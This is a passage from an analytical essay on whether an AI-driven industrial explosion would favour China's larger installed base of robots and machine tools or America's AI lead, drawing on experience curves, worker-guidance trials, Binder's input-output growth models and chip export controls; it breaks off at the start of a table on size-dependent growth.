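The value of a head start depends heavily on whether experience fades. Suppose Country A has made the same number of robots every year for 20 years. Country B starts from nothing, matches A's yearly output at once and cannot learn from A. In both countries, each doubling of experience cuts the cost of making a robot by 20%. If experience never fades, then after three years A has 23 years of production experience and B has three, so B's robots cost almost twice as much to make as A's. If 39% of experience is lost each year, B already has more than three quarters of A's useful experience after three years, and its costs are only about 9% higher.

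In the second case, B's difficulty is matching A's output. A's advantage would come from its current factories and suppliers, and the robots it made ten years ago would hardly matter.

### Experience curves for robots

An experience curve applies the same idea to the full cost of a product, including materials and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar wanted to know how many times robot production must double before the cost halves, but they found no trustworthy data for robots, so they relied on estimates for other industries. The table below lists some of these estimates, and its last column converts each one into the fall in cost per doubling of production.

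| Industry | Doublings needed to halve cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five doublings. The investment firm ARK Invest gives the only figure for robots, at the optimistic end of the range, but has not published the data behind it. The figure for the whole economy nearly matches Wright's curve for aircraft. If only half the measured fall in cost comes from experience, as in the wartime data, halving the cost through experience alone would take about six doublings instead of three.

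Makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so three doublings of that output would be only 128,000. A country with little experience making humanoids could get through the first three doublings quickly if it had the parts. Robot arms have been in production for decades, so another three doublings of all the arms ever made would take much longer. China's advantage from past production is therefore easier to match in humanoids than in arms, unless experience with arms carries over. It probably does for reducers and motors, but less so for hands.

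### Trials of AI guidance

AI could weaken the advantage of an experienced workforce by giving newcomers the know-how they lack. Some of the best evidence comes from office work. Eastwood describes a study by MIT and Stanford researchers in which an AI assistant suggested replies to contact-centre agents during conversations. Productivity rose by 14% on average and by about a third for the least experienced agents, while the most experienced gained little. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including those of the best agents, so it passed on knowledge that nobody had written in a manual.

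AI sometimes helps skilled workers more than novices. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which 40 sales agents dealt with 3,144 customers, with or without an AI chatbot that handled the first part of the call. The chatbot filtered out uninterested customers, leaving the agents with more difficult ones. Skilled agents benefited much more, and less skilled agents became slower. The review concludes that novices gain more when AI guides them as they work, while experts gain more when AI and people each do part of the work.

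Factories are likely to use AI in both ways. A trainee who follows step-by-step instructions on a headset is like the contact-centre agent. A technician in an automated plant is like the sales agent, because machines do the routine work and people deal with broken parts and unusual faults. AI guidance could therefore help a country with few experienced workers staff its first robot plants, while growing automation would make a country's existing experts more valuable.

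Evidence from factories is more limited. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested AI help with visual inspection at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in 2021. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience. Workers who could see which part of the image the AI had flagged as possibly defective inspected more accurately than those who saw only its assessment. The result is relevant because inspection is one of the jobs that FANUC has struggled to automate. But both groups had AI help, so the experiment did not measure the gain over working without it, and it included no novices.

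*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024) deals more directly with tacit knowledge. Over two years, its researchers gave factory operators voice assistants and chatbots designed to collect and share what workers knew about running the machines. Operators thought the tools could help them solve production problems faster, but they worried about surveillance and the effort of recording their knowledge. They also found the tools worse than a colleague in some ways. An AI system can pass on only what it has observed or been told, and experienced workers may have little reason to help train a replacement.

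In 2026, even scientists were still mostly imagining such help with hands-on work. Those interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) had often taught themselves to build and repair equipment by trial and error. They wanted an assistant they could talk to while their hands were busy, with diagrams on a nearby screen, though some strongly disliked the idea of unprompted advice. When the problem was poor eyesight or too few hands, they tended to imagine a robot instead.

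None of these studies measured how much more a new factory worker can build with AI guidance. The contact-centre result makes a substantial gain plausible, and later AI systems are much more capable than the ones in that study and the Siemens trial. But a support agent works entirely in words, which an AI system can supply directly, while a trainee fitting a bearing can press too hard even with perfect instructions.

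### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to estimate that physical output would rise tenfold before robots take over. More productive workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving from office work to manual work would double it again. The product is 12, which they round to about 10. They say they are uncertain about each factor.

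The estimated doubling of output from better workers rests mainly on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. Davidson and Hadshar also note that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but wages vary with location and danger as well as skill. A doubling is most plausible where people set their own pace, as in repair and construction. On an assembly line, the slowest station limits output, so a faster worker at another station doesn't increase it. Doubling output per worker on Wright's curve takes nearly nine times as much accumulated production, so it is a large gain to expect from spoken advice. A gain of about a third, as among the novice support agents, is a more cautious assumption.

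The threefold gain from better organisation is the largest of the three estimates and probably the least well supported. The best firms may owe their lead to newer machines or more valuable products, which advice alone would not give to other firms. They may also employ better workers, in which case the estimate counts some of the gain twice. Chad Syverson reported in a 2011 review that American plants near the top of their industry get about twice as much output from the same inputs as plants near the bottom. Raising a typical plant to near the top would therefore add about 40% to its output. In China and India the gap was more than five to one, which suggests that Chinese industry had much more to gain from better management, at least in the years the data covered.

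Doubling the number of manual workers is possible in theory. The United States employs about 160 million people, and moving another 12 or 13 million into factories would take only about 8% of them. China would have to move a larger share of its workforce to double its much bigger manufacturing sector. But the new workers would be inexperienced, and the turnover study suggests that new staff cause hidden faults. They would also need machines. A plant that works one shift can add a second with the same equipment, but a plant that already runs day and night would need more equipment.

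The estimate ignores this last limit by multiplying the gains from labour directly. A common rule of thumb in economics gives labour a weight of about 0.6 in production and equipment 0.4. With equipment fixed, the two labour gains together quadruple effective labour but raise output only 2.3-fold (4 to the power 0.6). With the full threefold gain from organisation, the total is about sevenfold. If instead workers improve by a third, organisation improves by 40% and the manual workforce grows by half, output roughly doubles. AI could raise output further by finding ways to run equipment for longer hours or by redesigning whole processes. Even so, a tenfold rise requires every factor to turn out well, and two- to sevenfold seems a more reasonable range for the first few years.

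A twofold rise would still be extraordinary. If both countries got the same percentage gain, China's absolute gain would be larger because it has a much larger workforce, but its relative lead would stay the same. Syverson's figures suggest that China's percentage gain would be bigger. The United States could offset some of this by adding proportionally more factory workers than China, especially if AI guidance helps novices most.

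How long this advantage lasts depends on the price of robots. Once a robot does a job more cheaply than a guided worker, millions more workers who can do it no longer add much to output. The skills of people who assemble spindles, fit cables and repair robots would probably stay valuable longest, because factories have found those tasks hardest to automate.

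## Growth models of an economy that builds its own machines

Once robots can do even the last jobs left to skilled workers, the size of the workforce no longer limits production. Growth then depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the maximum rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder has estimated this maximum, called the self-reproduction rate, by applying von Neumann's method to American input-output tables.

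Leontief's tables have worked well in ordinary planning. In 1945 he used them to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. An economy without workers would differ from the data in such tables much more than the 1950 economy differed from the data he used.

### A two-sector example

Suppose an economy consists only of steel mills and machine shops, and both use the same kind of machine. A machine in a mill makes one load of steel a year. A machine in a shop turns three loads of steel into three new machines a year. One machine in ten wears out each year.

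With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest if 75 work in the mills and 25 in the shops. The mills make 75 loads of steel, the shops turn them into 75 new machines, and 10 old machines wear out, so the stock grows by 65. The self-reproduction rate is therefore 0.65 a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the stock doubles in about 13 months.

An economy with 1,000 machines in the same proportions also grows at 0.65 a year. If the 100 machines instead start out evenly divided, the mills make only enough steel for 50 new machines, and two thirds of the shops' capacity stands idle. Growth falls to 0.40 a year until enough new machines have gone to the mills.

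Better technology helps most at the slower step. If each machine in the mills made twice as much steel, the best possible rate would rise from 0.65 to 1.10. Doubling what each machine in the shops can build would raise it only to 0.76.

### The estimate from US data

The first part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, does this calculation for 398 sectors of the US economy in 2017. Let *x* be the list of every sector's yearly output. If all output goes back into production, then:

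x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

*A* gives the materials and services each sector uses up per dollar of output, and *D* gives the replacements for worn-out equipment and buildings. *B* is the stock of capital each sector needs per dollar of yearly output, so g·B·x is the new capital the economy needs to grow at rate *g*. When every sector grows at the same rate, only one value of *g*, the self-reproduction rate, balances the equation with positive outputs.

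The model then adds the cost of replacing workers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the physical work of about four people, and about $425,000 of data-centre equipment does the mental work of 130 people. The table gives annual growth rates.

| How intensively plants run | Free labour | With robots and computers | Doubling time with robots and computers | Robots and computers at ten times the cost |
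|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 12 months | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with stops for maintenance (emergency use) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 11 months | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week without stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 7 months | 0.69 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, since robots need no sleep but machines still have to cool and cutting tools wear out. The cost of robots and computers makes little difference to the result. However, the tenfold test does not cover all the uncertainty, because estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. Binder responds that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly, so expensive computing would not hold growth back for long.

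The fastest-growing economy would also make very different things from today's:

| Sector | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | not listed | 1.4% |
| Data centres | not listed | 0.5% |

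The first six sectors grow from about a tenth of output to more than 60%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output, so even in an economy staffed entirely by robots, far more production would go to buildings, machinery and metal than to robots.

The calculation treats the economy as closed, so it assumes that the United States could make everything it now imports, including precision reducers and rare-earth magnets, about as easily as its tables imply. This assumption matters little for a country's long-run growth, but it leaves out the shortages that would come first.

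### What would slow growth down or speed it up

The rate of 0.79 at emergency use leaves out several factors that slow growth. If poorer ores and replacing fossil fuels double the capital that mining needs, the rate falls to 0.70. Waiting an average of six months for buildings and one month for equipment reduces it to 0.59, a doubling time of 14 months. If people also consume as much of the output as a standard economic model of saving implies, the rate falls to 0.32 and doubling takes 2.2 years.

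Energy is the most serious resource limit. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's remaining oil. With a fully electric grid, the rate before construction delays would be about 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder accepts that four hours is too little for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is optimistic. Metals are less of a problem because most machinery is steel and iron ore is plentiful.

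Delays cost more as growth gets faster. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with an economy of one sector, in which new capital starts work after a delay τ:

g = a·e^(−g·τ)

Here *a* is the growth rate without the delay. If *a* is 1 and the delay is half a year, *g* is 0.70. Doubling *a* raises *g* only to 1.13, or by about 60%, because each new machine still takes half a year to start contributing.

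Fast construction gives a country a modest advantage. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Plants usually take about one year to build in China and two in the West. By the series' figures at emergency use, a country would grow at 0.66 per year with one-year construction and 0.59 per year with two-year construction, which implies doubling times of 13 and 14 months.

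New production methods could have a larger effect. Today's factories are designed to save labour and use equipment built to last for decades. In an automated economy, labour would be nearly free and a machine's later years would matter little, since an economy that doubles every year would grow a billionfold in a machine's 30-year life. Such an economy could also omit offices, vehicle cabs and payroll departments. The third part estimates that these kinds of changes, using only existing or historical technology, would raise the self-reproduction rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

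Removing offices and other things that only human workers need is the best supported of these changes, and by itself it raises the rate to 0.88 after accounting for construction delays. The higher figures depend on how flimsy equipment can be and how far factories can replace machinery with labour. Estimates of how far they can do so come from small changes in wages, whereas robots and computers would cut the cost of a worker by about 92%.

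### Two rougher routes to about a year

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar doubling time in 2025 with much simpler arithmetic. They first estimated how long factories take to produce their own value. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so factories would take about two years to replace that capital. (Their page mistakenly gives both figures in billions instead of trillions.) If the factories reinvested their output continuously, they would grow at a rate of 0.48 a year, ignoring wear, and double in about 17 months.

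Human labour makes up about half of production costs, so value added overstates what the equipment contributes, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time. Automated factories can also run day and night, which shortens it by roughly the same factor. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

The second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, repaying a $100,000 purchase price in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the cost of a factory that will last for years, and a rapidly growing robot population would need new factories immediately. Accounting for this lengthens the doubling time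 to one or two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

Davidson and Hadshar give this second estimate less weight, rightly, because it values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied. The first estimate doesn't independently confirm Binder's result, because they credit the method to a suggestion from Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's series. A commenter on the third part of the series describes a separate estimate, also about a year, for a machine shop that copies itself with human staff. The estimates agree well enough to make a doubling time of one or two years plausible with current technology, but all except the machine shop estimate assume that machines can do every job.

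### What a starting stock of machines is worth

None of these rates depends on how many machines a country has at the start. To find out what a head start is worth, one needs a model in which an automated sector grows up inside an ordinary economy. Binder uses a simple one:

dK/dt = g·K + s·Y

*K* is the capital of the automated sector and *g* is its self-reproduction rate. *Y* is the yearly output of the ordinary economy, which stays constant, and *s* is the share of that output that investors put into the automated sector. The first term is machines making machines, and the second is capital that comes from outside. Multiplying both sides by e^(−g·t) and integrating gives:

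K(t) = K0·e^(g·t) + (s·Y/g)·(e^(g·t) − 1)

*K0* is the capital that the automated sector has at the start, which Binder sets close to zero. Both terms end up growing at rate *g*, so a larger starting stock raises the whole path and leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Rearranging the formula gives the number of years by which a country with a starting stock of *K0* is ahead of one that starts with nothing:

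time gained = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·K0/(s·Y))

When *K0* is small, this is very close to K0/(s·Y), the time that outside investment takes to pay for the same stock.

The United States spends about 13% of its GDP on structures, equipment, housing and other physical capital. If all of that went into the automated sector, total output would double in about five years. If investors put in 0.1% of GDP, it would double in about twelve years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about seven years, because the automated sector grows exponentially and soon makes up for a smaller start.

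Replacing the 5 million industrial robots now in use worldwide with new ones would cost about $154 billion, roughly what the United States spends on physical investment in two weeks. According to the International Federation of Robotics, a year's installations reached a record value of $16.7 billion. Factories installed about 542,000 robots that year, at an average of about $31,000 each. US physical investment is about $4 trillion a year, or 13% of a GDP of roughly $31 trillion.

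That figure covers only the arms. If an arm is a third of the cost of a finished cell, the 5 million cells would cost about $460 billion. If *g* is 0.56, an economy that started with all of them would be six weeks ahead. In 2024 China had about 1.6 million more robots than the United States. Finished cells for those extra robots would cost about $150 billion, which the United States invests in two weeks.

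No investor could buy 5 million robots in two weeks, or even in six. At the 2025 rate, the world's factories would take more than eight years to install that many. The model treats all capital as interchangeable, so a dollar now spent on building a house could immediately produce a dollar's worth of gear-grinding machines instead. But a sudden rush of money would first raise prices. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, and physical goods to become more expensive in the short run.

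The two-week figure therefore shows that robot arms are a small part of a modern economy, but it does not show how quickly a rival could replace them, because that depends on the industries that make the arms.

A larger starting stock would save more time. If all $5.4 trillion of capital in US manufacturing could join the automated sector on the first day, it would save about one year. Twice as much capital, with the same outside investment, would save about 20 months, so the second $5.4 trillion adds less than the first. This example overstates the gain because most of those factories make consumer goods and would need new equipment before they could make machines.

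### Why the first doubling takes longest

Binder's more detailed model of the transition drops the assumption that all capital is interchangeable. It divides the US economy into 71 sectors, each of which can produce only as much as its installed capital allows. A planner chooses investments to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries, while households keep consuming at today's level. No single figure describes the economy's size during such an upheaval, so Binder tracks energy output, which everything else depends on. The table shows how many years energy output takes to grow, excluding construction delays.

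| Energy output | Free labour, current machine use | Paid-for robots and computers, current use | Paid-for robots and computers, emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The first doubling is slow because the industries that make machinery, metals and buildings are a small part of the present economy. These industries can expand quickly, and in the model the output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months. Power generation is already a large sector and needs a great deal of equipment, so its expansion has to wait until the machine makers have grown. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached the mix of industries that grows fastest, and energy output doubles in just over a year at emergency use.

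Construction delays make each doubling take longer. At emergency use, with half of output going into investment and a delay of half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Raising investment above about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the machine-making industries cannot expand any faster.

Reusing existing capital would speed growth very little. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most of the assets a fast-growing economy would not need are housing, shops, offices and hospitals, which make poor factories and are already in use. Even if builders could recover an unrealistically large share of the materials and equipment, energy output would double only a few months sooner.

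Converting car plants can produce many more robots early on without bringing the doubling of energy output much closer. Wartime conversions greatly increased the output of tanks and planes, but they expanded production of only a few goods, while in Binder's model the whole industrial system has to expand. Also letting households in the model put off buying cars and other durable goods adds a negligible gain, since these make up less than 2% of consumption.

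The model also gives a rough estimate of how much time a better mix of industries would save. A country that already had the ideal mix would double its energy output in about 12 months at emergency use and 16 months at current use. By the time energy output had grown eightfold, that country would be about two years ahead of the United States at emergency use and nearly four years ahead at current use. The ideal mix leaves no room for ordinary consumption, so no country has anything close to it, and these leads are upper limits.

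They are still many times larger than the six weeks that the world's stock of robot cells is worth in the simpler model. A country with large machine-tool, metal and construction industries can make more robots and the plants that make their parts, while a country that owns many robots but imports its machine tools has equipment that works only until it wears out. China's three- or fourfold lead in machine-tool output is therefore more valuable for starting an industrial explosion than its fivefold lead in robots.

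The model's 71 sectors are too broad to capture every shortage. A single machinery sector covers both easily made pumps and precision grinders, so in the model, both can expand together. Even if reducer output rose tenfold over three years, it would double only about every 11 months, so a doubling of all machinery output within months is probably too optimistic for the parts robots need most.

### Would China's rate be higher?

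Binder found no reliable data for China, so every figure above is for an economy with American production methods. Binder expects a somewhat faster rate in China because its industry uses more labour and less capital per unit of output. Once robots can cheaply replace the workers, an economy that needs less capital can copy itself sooner.

American history supports this reasoning. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the self-reproduction rate of the US economy, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since 1947. Factories replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital needed to make each ton of steel. A mill with fifty workers and simple equipment is a bad investment at today's wages, but it would be a good one if robots did the work.

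Comparisons between rich countries weakly support the same conclusion. Using coarser tables for 2018, the first part of the series estimates free-labour rates of 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.54 for the United States. Germany and Japan have lower rates than the United States despite having more robots per factory worker. However, differences in how countries measure capital could easily produce gaps of this size, and the same method gives implausibly high rates for Ireland and the United Kingdom.

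If China does have this advantage, it may not last. Its factories are installing machinery quickly, which moves them towards the capital-heavy methods of richer countries. China's rivals could also return to methods that use more labour once robots make labour cheap. The third part of the series assumes such a return when it combines American production methods from different decades.

### Objections to fast growth

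Critics of Binder's series have suggested that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because the plants that make them are extremely complex and take years to build. Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy can compensate for long lead times by building more chip plants. Binder acknowledges not having studied the question in detail and accepts that a chip shortage could be hidden inside a broader sector. The reply is convincing for an economy that has had time to adjust, but weaker for the first few years, when a shortage of even a cheap part can stop production. Robots' motor controllers can use older types of chip, which are easier to make in quantity, so a shortage would probably affect the AI systems that control the robots more than the robots' bodies.

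A deeper objection is that the tasks machines cannot do limit total output. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the growth economists Jones and Tonetti compare such tasks to the weakest links in a chain. They calculate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines kept improving at their actual pace, 87% of the productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for additional tasks. By their estimate, which they call heroic, businesses automate only about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, half of today's unautomated tasks would still need people in 34 years.

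Binder replies that workers replaced by machines can move to the remaining tasks. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, and by then AI will probably have automated the last tasks too. This works only if the displaced workers can do those tasks. If the last 5% of the work were fitting cables and assembling spindles, and only a tenth of the workforce could learn to do it, production could only double before it ran short of people. AI guidance that helped novices learn those jobs would raise the limit.

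Limited demand is less of a problem at first. Bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, according to Binder. Even if energy output doubled every year after the initial transition, meeting that demand would take most of a decade. Governments might also want more weapons and power plants as long as their rivals kept building them. It is harder to say who could pay, because people who lose their wages cannot buy much, however cheap goods become. The answer depends on how owners and governments share the output, which input-output tables cannot show.

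Adoption could also be slow. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and has not yet hit the expected roadblocks. But most of that spread is in software, and factories and warehouses are still testing humanoids. Binder regards a few years of delay as trivial compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. That is reasonable for judging whether an industrial explosion will happen at all. But a few years matter for who leads because, as Binder also points out, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

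The same applies to regulation. Binder argues that if one country forbids automated industry, another will allow it and become far richer. Forethought, which interviewed Binder about the series, writes in its summary of the argument that competition makes restraint unstable. Strict rules could therefore slow growth where they apply and determine which country leads, without preventing growth elsewhere. The third part of the series gets its higher rates by assuming that AI eliminates all the time now spent on permits and other regulation. If buildings instead took an average of two years to become productive, the first part's rate at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.48, and doubling would take 17 months.

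These disagreements help explain why economists' forecasts are so much lower. In their main projection, Jones and Tonetti expect AI to raise output by only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap largely to how seriously economists take weak links. The forecasts also differ because economists usually forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output. If machines became a hundred times more plentiful and their prices fell almost a hundredfold, physical output would rise far more than GDP.

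Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen. That is largely right, but it also means that calculations which assume full automation cannot refute such forecasts. Grilo (2026) makes this point in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, writing that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine nine counterarguments to explosive growth, including the pace of automation. Input-output tables can show how fast factories would multiply without workers, but whether factories can run without workers depends on whether engineers can automate the last jobs on the production line.

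## A larger installed base against better AI

If engineers automate the last jobs, the country with more factories starts the industrial explosion with a lead. A rival with better AI might offset that lead by starting sooner, growing faster or getting more out of each machine. The advantage it would need can be calculated with simple formulas. For China and the United States, the result depends heavily on which industrial gap one measures and on how long an AI lead lasts.

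### What a ratio is worth in years

If China has *R* times the industrial capacity of the United States and both double at the same pace, the United States needs log2(*R*) doublings to reach China's current level. In 2025 China installed 9.2 times as many industrial robots as the United States, a ratio equal to about 3.2 doublings. At that ratio, the United States would be 3.2 years behind if capacity doubled every year and 6.4 years behind if it doubled every two years.

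If the United States grows faster, it eventually draws level:

time to draw level = ln(R) / (g_US − g_China)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and each *g* is a country's continuous annual growth rate. An American economy that doubled every six months (a rate of 1.39) would catch a Chinese one that doubled every 12 months (0.69) in 3.2 years. By then Chinese capacity would have grown about ninefold and American capacity about 85-fold. Halving the doubling time is a lot to expect of better AI, though. If the United States doubled every nine months instead, catching up would take 9.6 years.

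The table repeats the calculation for other measures, using a ratio of 1.8 for manufacturing value added and 3.5 for machine-tool output (the middle of the estimated range).

| Measure | China-to-US ratio | Lead in doublings | US delay if both double every two years | Time to draw level if the US doubles every 9 months and China every 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
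| Machine-tool output | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 years | 5.4 years |
| Operational stock of robots, 2024 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 years | 7.1 years |
| Robot installations, 2025 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 years | 9.6 years |
| Robot installations in metal and machinery, 2025 | about 26 | 4.7 | 9.4 years | 14.1 years |

Assuming annual doubling, China's lead is ten months when measured by manufacturing value added and almost five years when measured by new robot installations in metal and machinery firms. The robot comparison is the least reliable because the American figures are incomplete. Machine-tool output, probably the best single measure, puts China a little under two years ahead.

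These delays assume that both economies have already shifted towards making machinery. If all American industry instead grew only as fast as Binder expects electricity generation to grow, doubling in about four years and again in another two, it would take five to six years to reach 3.5 times its present capacity. Machine makers can expand sooner, so the real delay would probably be between two and six years.

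### What better AI would have to achieve

The next table shows how large each kind of AI advantage would have to be if it were the only one. It assumes that China's capacity doubles every year once its own loop has begun.

| China-to-US ratio | Earlier start for the US | US doubling time needed to draw level in five years | One-off gain in output per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 10 months | 10.3 months | 1.8-fold |
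| 3.5 | 22 months | 8.8 months | 3.5-fold |
| 9.2 | 38 months | 7.3 months | 9.2-fold |

The figures for an earlier start are slightly too low because they leave out any growth in Chinese capacity before China's loop begins. If China's annual robot installations kept rising by 7.5% a year, the middle of the IFR's forecast range, the United States would need to start 43 months earlier to make up a ratio of 9.2.

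A gain in output per machine helps the United States catch up with China only if China gains less. AI guidance for workers and managers might raise physical output two- to sevenfold before robots take over. But if it raised American output sixfold and Chinese output threefold, the ratio of Chinese to American output would only halve.

These advantages also compound, because machines that produce more can build new machines sooner. In the earlier example of an economy of steel mills and machine shops, doubling every machine's output raises the growth rate from 0.65 to 1.40 a year. If only the United States had this gain, its 9.2-to-1 disadvantage would immediately fall to 4.6 to 1, and it would catch up about two years later. A twofold advantage in running factories could therefore overcome a ninefold disadvantage in robots if it lasted those two years.

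Differences in saving could have a similar effect without any difference in AI. Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output, and roughly every year if it reinvested everything. A country that reinvested everything would overtake, in about eight years, a rival that started at 9.2 times its size and reinvested half.

### How long AI leads last

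American developers had the most capable models in the first half of 2026, but Chinese developers were close behind. By January, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index at a quarter of the price. *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (Luong, 2026), uses this as evidence that "open" models have nearly caught up. The developer of an open model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run it.

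American companies then moved ahead again. In April Anthropic gave selected partners access to a stronger model, Mythos Preview, and in May Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on chip exports, and the case for those controls is strongest if the American lead is real but fragile. Still, the January scores are also consistent with an American lead of months. The benchmarks mostly test work done on a computer, so they don't measure how well either country's models would run a steel mill.

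A lead of months looks small compared with the difference in computing power. By Luong's figures, xAI used about 33 times as much to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. These were the largest known training runs of 2025 in the US and China. Evidently, much of what the extra computing achieved soon reached China, or Chinese developers found ways to do the same with less computing.

A steady lag matters much less than a permanent difference in growth rates. If Chinese factories get each improvement in AI four months after American ones, they go through the same acceleration four months later. The United States gains only four months of growth, which is 26% at annual doubling. That would not offset even the smallest ratio in the tables.

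Anthropic thinks that closing loopholes could lock in an AI lead of 12 to 24 months. With annual doubling, that lead would amount to a factor of two to four. A factor of two would be enough to offset China's lead in manufacturing value added, and a factor of four would also offset its lead in machine tools, but neither would offset its lead in robot installations.

The same lag matters more when growth is faster. If capacity doubled every month, it would grow 16-fold in four months. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers an extreme case in which one company has a monopoly on the best AI, acquires $1 trillion of machinery and then has nine months before its rivals catch up. To overtake the world's $400 trillion of productive capital in that time, its machines would have to double in number about once a month. If they doubled once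 a year, it would take 8.6 years. Davidson would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AI reaches human level, although he later added that it looked more plausible if AI systems had first rapidly improved themselves.

### Could the United States keep AI out of Chinese factories?

American companies and officials can restrict access to a particular model, at least briefly. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and Binder notes that the US government temporarily put export controls on the company's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

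The abilities of these models are harder to keep from spreading. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have collected the outputs of American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts and trained their own models on those outputs, a technique called distillation. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies also train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

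Factories may not need the best models. Luong argues that small models adapted to a single task could matter most in industry, and cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that such models cost a tenth to a thirtieth as much as a leading model. For example, a team at Shanghai AI Lab built InternVLA-M1, a robot-control model, from one of Alibaba's small open models. Restrictions on the most advanced chips do little to prevent this kind of work.

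Luong describes a plant in Guangdong where AI quality inspection, using data from high-definition cameras, cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. This shows that AI is useful in a factory, but not that it can run one without staff. An AI system that planned production, diagnosed unfamiliar faults and redesigned processes might need a large model and many chips for every plant.

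China would then be short of chips even if it had the model. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chip controls could therefore limit how many Chinese factories use advanced AI at the same time. These controls are the most promising way for the United States to turn its AI lead into a lasting industrial lead, but nobody has yet shown how much computing power an unstaffed factory needs.

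China could also respond in kind. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China's control of magnets and batteries as a chokehold on robot supply chains. Such a contest would slow both countries, and the one with larger stocks of chips or magnets would hold out longer.

### Growth that speeds up with size

The calculations so far assume that a large economy grows no faster than a small one with the same technology. Davidson questions this assumption in an essay for Forethought. After full automation, a country can turn output into more AI systems and robots, which also do research. A larger economy may then improve its technology sooner and grow faster.

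If twice the size means twice the growth rate, output follows this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

*Y0* is the starting size and *t* is the number of years. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, *k*, times the current size. Suppose Country A starts at size 2 and Country B at size 1, with *k* equal to 0.05 in both. A initially grows at 10% a year and B at 5%.

| Year | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
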